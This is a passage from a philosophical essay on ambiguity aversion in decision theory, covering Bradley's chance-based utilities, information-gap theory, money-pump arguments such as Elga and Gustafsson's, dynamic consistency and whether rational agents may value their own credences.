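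We can't distinguish these interpretations by looking at choices about gains, so Bradley considers losses. Suppose the person with the three-ball urn must choose red or black, and loses $100 if that colour is drawn. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should choose red. But if the first increase in the chance of a loss matters most to her, a chance x of losing might have utility −√x. Red is then worth −0.58 and black about −0.46, so she chooses black, even though its odds are unknown. The same attitude to chances that makes her avoid ambiguity about gains can make her seek it about losses.

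People often seek ambiguity about losses, which favours Bradley's view, but the evidence is mixed. He cites experiments by Alex Voorhoeve, Lisa Stewart and Ken Binmore that found little ambiguity aversion or ambiguity seeking, and people in the health gambles were more wary of unknown odds when they could end up worse off. The smooth model can also produce ambiguity seeking if φ curves the other way for losses. A U with diminishing value everywhere also doesn't explain why people seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely, which would require U to curve upwards at low chances.

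Two-stage lotteries raise another difficulty for Bradley. He thinks that people who know the chances at both stages and fail to combine them correctly are plainly irrational. Yet Halevy found that people who avoid ambiguous urns tend to avoid such lotteries too. Bradley would have to say that the same people avoid the urns because of a reasonable taste and the lotteries because of an error.

### Attention to an open question

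Golman and colleagues explain the same choices by how it feels to think about them. They define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but can't answer with certainty. How much she thinks about it depends on its salience (how strongly her situation brings it to mind) and its importance (how much her utility depends on the answer). They assume that uncertainty is unpleasant in itself, but a person can still enjoy thinking about an open question if she likes the subject. In their model, she maximises expected utility, and her utility depends on her beliefs and her attention to them as well as on prizes.

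Someone comparing Ellsberg's urns doesn't know how many red balls Urn I holds, and she won't find out by betting on Urn II. But if she bets on Urn I, the number matters to her, so she thinks about it more, which she dislikes. Suppose winning has utility 1 and the extra attention lowers her utility by 0.02. A bet on red from Urn I then has an expected utility of 0.48, so she prefers to bet on red from an urn she knows has 49 red balls out of 100, even though her credence in drawing red from Urn I is one half.

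The theory can explain several variations that experimenters have found. People avoid an ambiguous bet more when they see it beside a bet with known odds, because the comparison draws their attention to the missing information. A football fan likes betting on football if he enjoys thinking about what he knows. An audience makes the unknown contents of an urn more important to the bettor, because he could be embarrassed as well as lose money. The theory also implies that a larger prize should make people more averse to ambiguity, because the prize makes the unanswered question more important to them.

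Golman and colleagues also apply it to a puzzle from the economist Mark Machina. An urn holds 50 balls that are red or yellow and 51 that are black or green, and the split within each group is unknown. The payoffs are in units of utility.

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 202 | 202 | 101 | 101 |
| B | 202 | 101 | 202 | 101 |
| C | 303 | 202 | 101 | 0 |
| D | 303 | 101 | 202 | 0 |

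Switching from A to B, or from C to D, moves 101 units from yellow to black, which gains half a unit on average because black is slightly more likely. If the payoffs are well chosen, people typically refuse the first switch and accept the second. Most models of ambiguity, including maxmin and the smooth model, have trouble explaining this pattern. On Golman and colleagues' account, the unknown proportions don't matter at all with bet A, so the bettor can stop thinking about them, whereas with C they matter only a little less than with D. This explanation requires the extra assumption that making a question irrelevant reduces attention to it more than making an important question slightly less important does.

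Golman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why people seek ambiguity about unlikely gains and likely losses unless it also includes distorted probability weights.

### Bets on baseball and university rankings

If people avoid bets that make them think about unpleasant questions, they should bet more on pleasant ones. Golman and colleagues tested this with 193 people at an arts festival in Pittsburgh in 2017. Each had $25 to bet on two players for the Pirates, the local baseball team. Some could bet on which player would get more hits, which fans like to see, over the next four weeks, and the others could bet on which would strike out more. Participants chose their stake before a coin toss decided which player they were backing, so everyone had an even chance of winning. One participant in five received the final balance as a gift card.

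People bet $17.43 on average on strikeouts and $2.39 more on hits. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but it fell to $2.20 and was no longer significant at that level once the researchers controlled for age, education and sex. They also expected a larger difference among keener fans but didn't find one. The coin fixed the chance of winning, so the experiment was about risk, and at best it supports the claim about pleasant subjects.

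In the other experiment, which did involve ambiguity, 418 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University ranked four ways of winning a $50 gift certificate from the university bookstore. Two were bets on a virtual coin toss, one on each side. The other two were bets on which of two computer science programmes, both ranked second in the country, would outrank the other in the next *U.S. News and World Report* rankings. Participants also ranked four similar options in which the uncertain bets were on whether biology or chemistry would have the worse rank. Those departments ranked near 40th, and the researchers told participants that both were in danger of falling out of the top 50.

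A participant counted as ambiguity averse if she preferred both sides of the coin to both bets on the rankings, and as ambiguity seeking if she preferred both bets to both sides of the coin. Most were averse on both subjects. But 15.5% were more tolerant of ambiguity about computer science than about the natural sciences, and 8.6% were less tolerant. Of the 35 people who were averse on one subject and seeking on the other, 33 were seeking on computer science.

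This is better evidence than the baseball bets, because the same people answered about both subjects and had no obvious reason to know more about one than the other. But the design changed both the prestige of the departments and the wording of the bets. Participants' average estimates for the two computer science bets also added up to 107%, compared with 102% for the natural sciences, so a little optimism may have contributed. About three quarters of participants had the same attitude on both subjects. Pleasure in the subject seems to affect some people's tolerance of ambiguity, but this doesn't establish that discomfort explains the usual aversion to ambiguous urns.

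### Four things a bettor might care about

If a person prefers Urn II because she wants to "know her chances", the preference can't be about her credence in winning, which is one half with either urn. Any pleasure she gets from hope, or pain from being unsure of the prize, is therefore the same for both. Her preference could be about at least four other things.

| What she cares about | What Urn II offers | What would make Urn I as good |
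|---|---|---|
| Her chance of winning | It is certain to be 1/2 | Urn I really holds 50 red balls, even if she never finds out |
| Her credences about that chance | She is sure what it is | She becomes sure that Urn I holds 50 red balls, even if she is wrong |
| The amount of evidence behind her credence | She has counted the balls | She gathers as much evidence about Urn I, and her credence stays at one half |
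| How it feels to think about the bet | No nagging question | She stops thinking about the contents of Urn I, though she knows no more |

Bradley's theory is about the chance itself, a fact outside the bettor's mind. The other three concern her own state, and it takes a separate argument to settle whether a rational agent may value that for its own sake. Golman and colleagues begin with missing information, but in their theory it lowers utility only through her beliefs and her attention to them, so either an answer or a distraction would help. Stefánsson and Bradley insist that feelings about chances must follow from the value placed on those chances. Many people would find it harder to accept a fatal disease that strikes one person in a billion than a common one. On their view, this example counts only if the news of the rare disease is worse to begin with and is harder to accept for that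 reason.

A bettor can also have more evidence without being surer of the chances. In a compound lottery that uses numbered tickets to decide how an urn is filled, she knows the whole procedure but is no surer of the urn's contents than if she knew nothing. Halevy's subjects who avoided such lotteries can't have been objecting to a lack of evidence about the procedure.

The timing of the draw could distinguish a concern for chances from a concern for knowledge. Suppose someone has already drawn a ball from each urn and hidden it. On a common view of chance, each ball's chance of being red is now 0 or 1. A bettor who cares about her chance when she bets no longer has a reason to prefer Urn II, but one who dislikes not knowing what Urn I contained still has one.

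### Whether redescription can rescue any choice

A theorist who is allowed to add features to the outcomes may be tempted to add whatever makes the choices consistent. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea seems irrational, but a defender could make these choices consistent by treating juice as a different outcome when the alternative is tea.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020) raise this kind of objection to Bradley in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. Bradley's redescription removes the shared outcomes on which Ellsberg's example depends. The choices then no longer violate the sure-thing principle, but only because the principle no longer applies to them. Mongin and Baccelli call this logically trivial. They think a proper solution should let a theorist infer the puzzling choices instead of merely being consistent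 with them.

Mongin and Baccelli also offer a rival description. Suppose the urn holds one red and two yellow balls, and a yellow ball is drawn. For Bradley, a bet on red has lost after a one-third chance of winning, and a bet on black has lost after no chance of winning. Mongin and Baccelli would instead add to each outcome the chance of drawing the colour that was drawn, which is two thirds here for both bets. The bets then have the same outcome whenever the ball is yellow, so Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle again. Mongin and Baccelli consider this description more natural because it adds only information about the draw in question, while the chance of winning depends on what the bet pays on other draws.

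In defence, Bradley argues that Savage's theory requires outcomes to include everything that matters to the agent. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that unlimited redescription would make decision theory trivial. They say their own change is principled because it builds chances into the outcomes and openly gives up Chance Neutrality, instead of inventing a new outcome for each awkward choice. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, likewise rejects the idea that "anything goes" in framing a decision.

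This seems a good answer to the rival description. A bettor wants to know how likely she was to win, but hardly anyone cares for its own sake how likely a yellow ball was. The charge of triviality is harder to dismiss. The two choices from the three-ball urn depend on separate comparisons of U, so a suitable U can fit any combination of them, including the reverse of Ellsberg's. But the theory can't fit every pattern of choices across urns, because what those two choices reveal about U restricts what the person can choose with other urns. Under the theory, she also can't value two bets differently when she has the same credences about the same possible chances of the same prize. If changing only the description of a bet changes its appeal without changing her credences, as Fox and colleagues' results suggest it can, the theory is wrong about those choices.

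Even some critics of redescribing outcomes regard Ellsberg's case as the most promising use of the method. *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?* tests whether redescriptions still work once they are developed into a proper theory, and concludes that they come close in Ellsberg's case. Part of the remaining dispute is about labels. Mongin and Baccelli classify the smooth model as a departure from expected utility, while Bradley uses the same formula for a single prize and calls it expected utility with chances as outcomes.

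The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that redescriptions need no substantive limits. A person with a strange desire may choose as she should, given that desire, and the fault is then in the desire. This approach makes it easy to show that someone who avoids Urn I maximises expected utility, but it does not settle whether she would lose money over a series of bets or whether what she wants is worth wanting.

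## Whether ambiguity-averse agents lose money or refuse free information

An ambiguity-averse person loses very little in a single choice between urns, so her critics have looked for problems in sequences of choices. They claim that she will sometimes pay to avoid free information, and that she can fall victim to a money pump, a sequence of choices in which she gives up, for no gain, something she could have kept for free. The claim about information starts from a theorem about agents who maximise expected utility.

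### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good compared choosing now with choosing after a free observation. Suppose an agent has to pick one act from a finite list, and exactly one of several propositions E is true. If she picks now, she gets the highest expected utility on the list,

max over f of EU(f).

If she first learns which E is true, she will pick whichever act then looks best. Waiting is therefore worth

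Σ P(E) · [max over f of EU(f | E)],

where EU(f | E) is the expected utility of f calculated with her probabilities conditional on E. Good proved that waiting is never worth less than choosing now.

The proof is short. Let f* be the act that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each thing she might learn:

EU(f*) = Σ P(E) · EU(f* | E).

Whatever she learns, she can still choose f*, so the best act given E is at least as good as f* given E. Replacing f* with the best act in each term therefore never lowers the sum, and it raises the sum unless f* is still a best choice whatever she learns.

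In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it is better not to bet. But one horse has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate forecast before betting can back the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (2022) credits the result to Savage as well as Good, and extends it to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making her certain of anything.

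The theorem assumes that the observation has no drawbacks of its own, such as a fee or distress at what she might come to believe, and that it doesn't affect the events she is betting on. It also assumes she is certain that she will conditionalise, that is, that her new credences will be her old ones conditional on what she has learned. Neth shows that without this certainty she may have reason to refuse free information. Suppose that a fair coin will be tossed twice, and she can bet on the second toss at the same stakes as in the horse race. She thinks there is a 10% chance that seeing the first toss would lead her into the gambler's fallacy. After heads, for example, she would be 90% confident of tails and would take a bet that loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the first toss therefore costs her an expected 5 cents, so she should refuse to look even though she maximises expected utility.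 In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

Refusing free information is therefore not always a sign of irrationality. Neth objects to arguments that reject a theory of choice merely because it sometimes recommends refusing. But the bettor in his example refuses because she expects to make a mistake, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse even when she is certain that she will follow her theory perfectly.

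### A fair coin and a bent one

Sir Percy is an example. He follows the maxmin rule, so he judges each bet by its worst case. Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, and U the proposition that a bent coin lands heads. The two coins are independent, and he knows only that the bent coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 if H is true is worth 50 cents to him. A ticket on U is worth 40 cents, and so is a ticket against U.

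Now suppose that someone offers to tell him whether the coins match, meaning that both landed heads or both landed tails, without telling him how either one landed. If q is the bent coin's chance of heads, the probability of two heads is q/2 and the probability of two tails is (1 − q)/2. These add up to one half, whatever q is. The probability of H is then

P(H | the coins match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q,

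P(H | the coins differ) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q.

Sir Percy began with a probability of exactly one half for H. Whichever answer he hears, that probability widens to a range from 0.4 to 0.6, an effect called dilation. The ticket on U doesn't change in value, because the probability of U remains q either way.

| Ticket | Value before the news | Value if the coins match | Value if the coins differ |
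|---|---|---|---|
| On H | 50 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| On H, less 1 cent | 49 cents | 39 cents | 39 cents |
| On H, less 2 cents | 48 cents | 38 cents | 38 cents |
| On U | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

Each answer taken alone has a sensible effect. If the coins match, a bet on the fair coin becomes a bet on the bent one, whose chances he doesn't know. But it is strange that he can foresee the change before he hears either answer. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case in 2009 to argue against representing beliefs by sets of probability functions. He objected that an agent with such beliefs violates a version of the Reflection Principle, which roughly requires the agent's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs the agent expects to have later.

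If a Bayesian had a credence of 0.4 in U, her credence in H would fall to 0.4 if the coins matched and rise to 0.6 if they differed. These average to one half, as Good's proof requires. Sir Percy values his ticket using q = 0.4 if the coins match and q = 0.6 if they differ. Both results look bad to him because he uses a different probability function for each, though no single function in his set makes both bad.

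He can lose money as a result. Suppose he holds the ticket on H less 1 cent, and will be free to swap it for the ticket on U once he learns whether the coins match. He knows he would then swap, because 40 cents is more than 39. But before he learns the answer, the ticket on U is worth 9 cents less to him than what he holds, so he would pay up to 9 cents not to find out. If someone offers to keep the answer from him for another cent, he accepts and ends up with the ticket on H less 2 cents. He could have kept it less 1 cent by turning down both that offer and the swap.

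### The proof without probabilities

A defender of ambiguity aversion might blame the maxmin rule, or the practice of updating every function in the set. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, block this reply with a proof that mentions neither. They assume that an agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive, and remain so when she learns something. She is ambiguity sensitive if, for some pair of outcomes and some propositions H and U, she prefers

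- a bet on H to a bet on U, and
- a bet against H to a bet against U,

where each bet gives the better outcome if she wins and the worse one if she loses. If H is the less ambiguous proposition, she is averse to ambiguity, and if U is, she seeks it. The definition doesn't depend on how she represents her uncertainty, so it covers the smooth model and theories that nobody has thought of yet.

Elga and Gustafsson's main assumption, which they call Learning Elimination, is that once the agent has learned a proposition, her preference between two acts must depend only on their outcomes in the states that are still possible. For example, if she is comparing two tickets in a lottery numbered from 1 to 500 and learns that the winning number is either 5 or 18, she need only look at what the tickets pay on those two numbers.

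Learning Elimination resembles the sure-thing principle, but it applies only after an agent has ruled some states out, whereas the sure-thing principle restricts her preferences before she learns anything. Assuming the sure-thing principle would beg the question, since the usual urn choices violate it. Sir Percy satisfies Learning Elimination, and many theorists who reject the sure-thing principle can accept it.

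The proof uses the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. The four bets pay as follows:

| Bet | H and U both true | Only H true | Only U true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On H | Wins | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| On U | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Against H | Loses | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Against U | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |

If she learns that H and U have the same truth value, only the two outer columns remain. The bets on H and on U are then identical, and so are the bets against H and against U. By Learning Elimination, she must be indifferent within each pair.

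If she learns that H and U have different truth values, only the two inner columns remain. A bet against H now pays what a bet on U pays, and a bet against U pays what a bet on H pays. Because her preferences are complete, she must either prefer the bet against H to the bet against U or find the bet against U at least as good.

Suppose she would prefer the bet against H. Then she would also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H, since those two bets pay the same as the two she just compared. So whatever she learned, she would find the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H, yet she prefers the bet on H now.

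Suppose instead that if she learned that the truth values of U and H differ, she would find the bet against U at least as good as the bet against H. If she learned that they were the same, she would be indifferent between the bets. So the bet against U would again be at least as good whatever she learned, even though she prefers the bet against H now.

Either way, she prefers one act, X, to another, Y, but knows that she will like Y at least as much as X whatever she learns. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal. To turn it into a loss, they assume that a small enough penalty makes X slightly worse, but not worse than Y. In Sir Percy's case the penalty is a cent. An agent who avoided ambiguity only to break exact ties would avoid the loss, but many of the people Ellsberg asked avoided ambiguity in other cases too.

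The agent starts with X minus one penalty and chooses whether to pay a second penalty to avoid the information. If she refuses, she will learn the answer and rationally swap to Y, whatever the answer is. Since she can predict this, refusing amounts to choosing Y, which she now likes less than X with two penalties. Refusing is therefore not rational, so she pays.

Arguments of this kind usually assume that an agent expects to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally, which many theorists doubt. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this assumption by considering only choices that she can reach without first choosing irrationally.

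An agent who doesn't look ahead loses money in a different way. Sir Percy starts with the ticket on U plus 1 cent, which he values at 41 cents. He swaps this for the ticket on H less 1 cent, which he values at 49. Once he hears whether the coins match, he swaps that whole package for the ticket on U, so he ends up with his original ticket and has lost a cent.

Ellsberg denied that ambiguity aversion amounted to "throwing away utility", but Elga and Gustafsson conclude that it does under very general conditions. Their proof doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, such as those who follow Bewley's rule, but Gustafsson has argued separately that incomplete preferences also lead to money pumps.

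### Two out of three

Others had reached similar conclusions, but with assumptions that a defender of ambiguity aversion could reject. Elga and Gustafsson review several of these arguments. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld showed that certain ambiguity-averse agents make sequences of choices that they considered inferior at the outset, but he relied on lotteries with known chances and on a strong form of reasoning backwards from later choices. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, an agent makes a dominated sequence of choices, one that turns out worse than an available alternative whatever happens, but she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. They thought that an agent who did foresee it would avoid such a sequence.

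An agent is dynamically consistent if, having made the best plan she can, she still prefers it as she carries it out. In 1993 the economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved that a dynamically consistent agent must have a single probability function if she also satisfies Savage's axioms other than the sure-thing principle, with some modifications.

Siniscalchi describes the resulting choice as picking two out of three: dynamic consistency, consequentialism (which in this literature means that preferences depend only on what can still happen), and allowing every attitude to ambiguity. A theory can't have all three in full, and each of the main defences of ambiguity aversion gives up part of one.

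He himself would give up dynamic consistency, and he argues that the result is reasonable, using one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples. In terms of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, suppose that a yellow ball pays $100 in any case, and a maxmin agent must choose whether red or black should pay $100 too. If she chooses now, she takes black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. If she instead waits to hear whether the ball is yellow, and hears that it isn't, the chance of red is between one third and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and two thirds, so she takes red. Before the news, the bet she would end up with is "red or yellow", whose chance of winning could be as low as one third, so she refuses the news.

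Siniscalchi denies that this agent dislikes information. If she could commit herself to black, she would be indifferent to hearing whether the ball was yellow. She refuses the news because she would then face a choice that she expects to make badly by her present standards. Sir Percy's case supports this. If he could bind himself, he would refuse to pay, swap his ticket on H for the one on U if the coins match, and keep it if they differ. The swap saves him a cent, because the two tickets win together when the coins match. The plan is worth 49.5 cents whatever the bent coin's chances are, half a cent more than always keeping his ticket. So the information would be worth having if he could trust himself to follow the plan.

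### Keeping to the plan

Perhaps Sir Percy should carry out that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have each appealed to it to block arguments of this kind. A resolute Sir Percy loses nothing to the money pump. But if the coins differ, he has to keep a ticket he values at 39 cents when he could have one he values at 40, and it is not obvious why an earlier plan should give him a reason to do that.

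Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, think a past commitment sometimes supplies such a reason. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets something they can't share. After it lands, she shouldn't toss again, because the loser would then have had an overall chance of three quarters and the winner only one quarter. Keeping to the result preserves the equal chances the toss gave them. But they see no comparable reason to be resolute about a bet on an ambiguous urn, because sticking to the plan would mean ignoring what one had learned about one's own prospects.

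The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff reach the same behaviour by adjusting the agent's beliefs. In their approach, the agent's updated preferences depend on the plan she made and the options she had, and she updates so that the plan stays attractive. When the coins differ, Sir Percy could stop considering chances above 0.59 for the bent coin. The ticket on H would then be worth 40 cents after subtracting 1 cent, the same as the ticket on U, so he would have no reason to swap.

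The adjustment looks odd if he starts with the opposite ticket. Suppose he holds a ticket against H, less 1 cent, and can swap it for one against U. To keep his original ticket when the coins differ, he has to stop considering chances below 0.41. The same news therefore makes him drop high or low chances depending on which ticket he holds. Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't apply to this adjustment because his preferences after the news no longer depend only on the outcomes still possible.

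Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that a rational agent has no independent reason to distort her beliefs in this way. Siniscalchi, who shares some of their misgivings, replied that the approach is meant to make later preferences depend on earlier choices. His reply shows that the approach is coherent, but not that the updated ranges are a believable response to evidence. If an agent uses a range to avoid claiming more than her evidence supports, it is hard to defend a range that depends on which ticket she holds.

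### Fitting the set to the information

Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of probability functions instead, and Siniscalchi reports that this has been the most popular approach in applications. The agent's set must contain every combination of the probabilities she allows for each piece of news and the probabilities she allows after it. For Sir Percy, the bent coin's chance of heads if the coins match can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and separately its chance if they differ can also be anything in that range. Call these r and s. His probability for H is then

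½ · r + ½ · (1 − s),

which is lowest at r = 0.4 and s = 0.6, where it is 0.4. So he values the ticket on H at 40 cents from the beginning. The news can't lower its value, and he has no reason to pay to avoid it.

But he avoids the money pump by giving up the preference that led to it. He no longer prefers the fair coin to the bent one, and he treats the fair coin's chance as if it were anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, even though he knows it is 0.5. He does this only because he might hear whether the coins match. If he expected different news, he would need a different set of probabilities.

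The restriction is more attractive when an agent knows in advance what she will learn and when, as an investor may know which figures a company publishes each quarter. She can be ambiguity averse about many things without conflicting with that schedule. Information outside the schedule can still cause her trouble if someone offers it. Elga and Gustafsson's proof shows that, as long as she remains ambiguity sensitive in their sense, there is always some information that would do so.

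### Whether paying shows that she is irrational

Nobody is likely to face Sir Percy's exact predicament, since it requires an unusual informant who knows whether two coins match and offers to reveal only that. But defenders of money-pump arguments don't need the predicament to be common, because they treat the loss as evidence of a conflict within the agent's preferences that exists even if nobody exploits it.

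Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge in a note that their conclusion also depends on showing that suitable agents who aren't ambiguity sensitive are safe from money pumps. They would also need to answer the many objections to inferring that agents are irrational because they can be exploited.

One of these objections comes from Neth's work. The bettor who fears the gambler's fallacy would rather pay a cent than see the first toss. She could have kept the cent by looking and then declining to bet, so she too has accepted a needless loss. Yet paying seems wise, given her doubts about herself. Neth argues more generally that uncertainty about one's own updating can make it reasonable to choose a sequence of actions that is sure to lose. A certain loss therefore can't show by itself that an agent is irrational, because that also depends on why she accepted it.

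Sir Percy's reason is worse than the bettor's. She is insuring herself against an error that she might not make, and that she would recognise if someone pointed it out. Sir Percy is paying to prevent a swap that he would otherwise certainly make, and that he would think correct at the time because it follows from his own theory.

A defender can still question whether Sir Percy could have kept his ticket for free. The rules allowed him to refuse both offers, but he knew that if he refused to pay he would later swap. If his real options were the ticket on H less 2 cents and the ticket on U, he took the one he preferred, and neither is better than the other in every state. This fits Siniscalchi's account of the agent who refuses the news about the yellow ball. Siniscalchi's standard of rationality rules out dominated choices, so Sir Percy violates it if keeping the ticket for free counts as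 an option, and otherwise meets it.

This seems to be a fair description of Sir Percy's position when he pays, but it is a weak defence of his preferences as a whole. Only his own later choice would stop him from keeping the ticket. If a theory of rational choice implies that he should pay to avoid a choice that it also implies he should make a minute later, with no mistake or change of taste in between, that counts against the theory. The objection is not decisive, because every way of removing the conflict also has drawbacks, and someone who is sure that thin evidence calls for caution may prefer to pay the cent.

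### An agent who cares about chances

The proof may not apply to someone who avoids Urn I because she values having a good chance of winning. This is an inference, since Elga and Gustafsson don't discuss such agents and Bradley and Stefánsson don't discuss the proof.

In the proof, a bet on H and a bet on U give the same pair of outcomes, but they give different outcomes for an agent like Bradley's, who distinguishes winning a dollar after a one-half chance from winning it after a chance of 0.4 or 0.6. Her preference for the ticket on H therefore doesn't make her ambiguity sensitive in Elga and Gustafsson's sense.

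Learning that the coins match doesn't make the tickets identical either. They pay the same amounts in the remaining states, but they can differ in the chances that came before. Learning Elimination requires her to be indifferent only between acts with the same outcomes, and the tickets' outcomes may differ.

Whether the news changes her preference depends on which chance she cares about. Suppose she cares about the chance she had when she placed the bet. As before, let winning have utility 1 and losing after a chance x have utility 0.2x. If she gives equal credence to 0.4 and 0.6 for the bent coin, the ticket on H is worth 0.550 to her and the ticket on U 0.548, whether the coins match or differ. Her preference can't reverse, because she maximises expected utility over outcomes that the news doesn't alter. The averaging step in Good's proof therefore holds for her.

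She might care instead about the chance she has just before the result. A device might first settle, with an even chance, whether the coins will match, and then produce the two results. After the first step, the chance of heads on the fair coin is no longer one half. It equals the bent coin's chance of heads if the coins are to match, and the bent coin's chance of tails if they are to differ. She might pay a small amount to make the device produce both results at once, but the money would buy her a one-half chance right up to the end. If the payment would only keep the first step secret, her chance would change anyway, so the ticket on H would be no better to her than the ticket on U, and she wouldn't pay.

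Bradley and Stefánsson defend a position close to this one. They consider a version of the three-colour urn in which a first draw settles whether the ball is yellow, and note that this draw changes how ambiguous the remaining bets are. They therefore reject reduction, the assumption that a plan carried out in stages must be exactly as good as a single act with the same payoffs. In their view, a person who cares about chances will sometimes avoid information or care about when uncertainty ends, and using this as an argument against her begs the question.

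None of this refutes the proof. Elga and Gustafsson can reply that they were never arguing against agents who maximise expected utility over richer outcomes. But this does limit what the proof can show about people, because we can't use it to determine which kind of agent someone is. The proof is strongest against those who defend ambiguity aversion as a response to limited evidence, since they usually accept that the two tickets offer the same outcomes.

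Mongin and Baccelli's complaint about trivial redescription also applies to this escape. An observer who counts only dollars would see no difference between Sir Percy and a person who pays a little to keep her chance at one half, because both end up poorer in every state than they needed to be. The person who pays to keep her chance can defend her choice only if the chance was worth the money. The same is true of someone who values knowing her odds. If she pays not to hear whether the coins match, she stays certain that her odds are even, and whether she has wasted her money depends on whether that certainty is reasonable to want.

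## Whether a rational agent may care about its own credences

Someone who pays to stay certain of her odds has belief-dependent utility, since she is spending money on her own state of mind. Many ordinary wishes also concern one's own beliefs, such as a patient's wish to feel sure that she is healthy or a mystery reader's wish to find out who the murderer was. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may want such things for their own sake, or only because true beliefs are useful.

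### Wanting a belief as one wants anything else

The permissive view holds that rationality requires an agent's preferences to be coherent but does not limit what they can be about. David Hume defended an extreme version in the eighteenth century, claiming that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. On the permissive view, an agent with coherent preferences may want a high credence in some proposition just as another agent wants money.

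The theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965 suits this view well. Savage's agent has credences in states and utilities for outcomes, while Jeffrey's agent has both for propositions. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For any propositions A and B,

V(A) = P(B | A) · V(A and B) + P(not B | A) · V(A and not B).

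"I believe that I am healthy" is a proposition, so it has a value like any other. But it may be welcome only because the belief is a sign of health. To find out whether a patient values the belief itself, we have to compare cases in which her health is the same:

| What the patient values | Healthy, believes it | Healthy, believes she is ill | Ill, believes she is healthy | Ill, believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
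| Health only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, and believing that she is healthy | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Health, and believing the truth | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Jeffrey's formula works equally well for all three rows, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) goes further in the same direction. Demski criticises what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function has to include a way of detecting them from a description of particles. Demski prefers to start from whatever the agent can think about. Tables and quarks are then equally basic, and the agent assigns values directly to events, without first valuing complete worlds.

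In one of his examples, an agent may push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads through the history of the world will find the push if there is one. If there isn't, the program runs forever and never returns −10, so this simple preference is not a computable function of worlds. But the agent can have a credence that it will eventually push the button, revise that credence as the days go by, and use it to decide what to do now.

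Demski's post allows for agents that value their own beliefs, though that is not its subject. An agent could value "I know what is in the urn" without a definition of knowledge in terms of particles. A reviewer on LessWrong replied that the case against utility functions was weak. The reviewer thought Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their values change with observation. The permissive view doesn't depend on who is right. Beliefs are states of brains or machines, so a utility function over physical worlds could also assign value to them, if someone could write the part that detects them.

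### Which differences can justify a preference

One argument for limiting what a rational agent may prefer about its own credences is that beliefs should depend only on evidence. Suppose someone offers a woman $1,000 to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. The money gives her a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence about the stars, and she probably couldn't form the belief at will. The argument seems right, but it only limits what should change her mind, so she is still free to wish she had the belief while believing only what her evidence supports.

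In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that a theorist should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers a trip to Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, so it is not the same outcome as staying at home after turning down Rome. For Broome, this defence works only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other.

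The constraint doesn't rule out caring about beliefs. A man whose wife is secretly unfaithful could reasonably prefer to know, because he doesn't want to be deceived, or not to know, because knowing would hurt. It is much harder to see what could justify preferring a credence of 0.62 that the number of stars is even to a credence of 0.61, if nothing else depends on it. Someone who avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn therefore needs a reason beyond the spread of her credences about its contents. She could say that the uncertainty is unpleasant, or that knowing one's situation is part of living well.

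A drawback of Broome's constraint is that someone has to judge which differences count, and people who disagree about the urn may disagree about that too. Schwarz accepts any desire as an input and will often criticise the same person as Broome for what she wants, but only Broome makes this criticism part of the theory of rational preference.

### Seeking and avoiding evidence

An agent's preferences about its own credences affect what it wants to learn, whether or not those preferences are rational. Let p be a patient's credence that she is healthy, and v(p) the value to her of having that credence. Suppose for now that v doesn't depend on whether she is actually healthy, and that she can do nothing useful with information about her health.

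If she is a Bayesian, she expects her credence to average out unchanged:

p = Σ P(e) · P(healthy | e),

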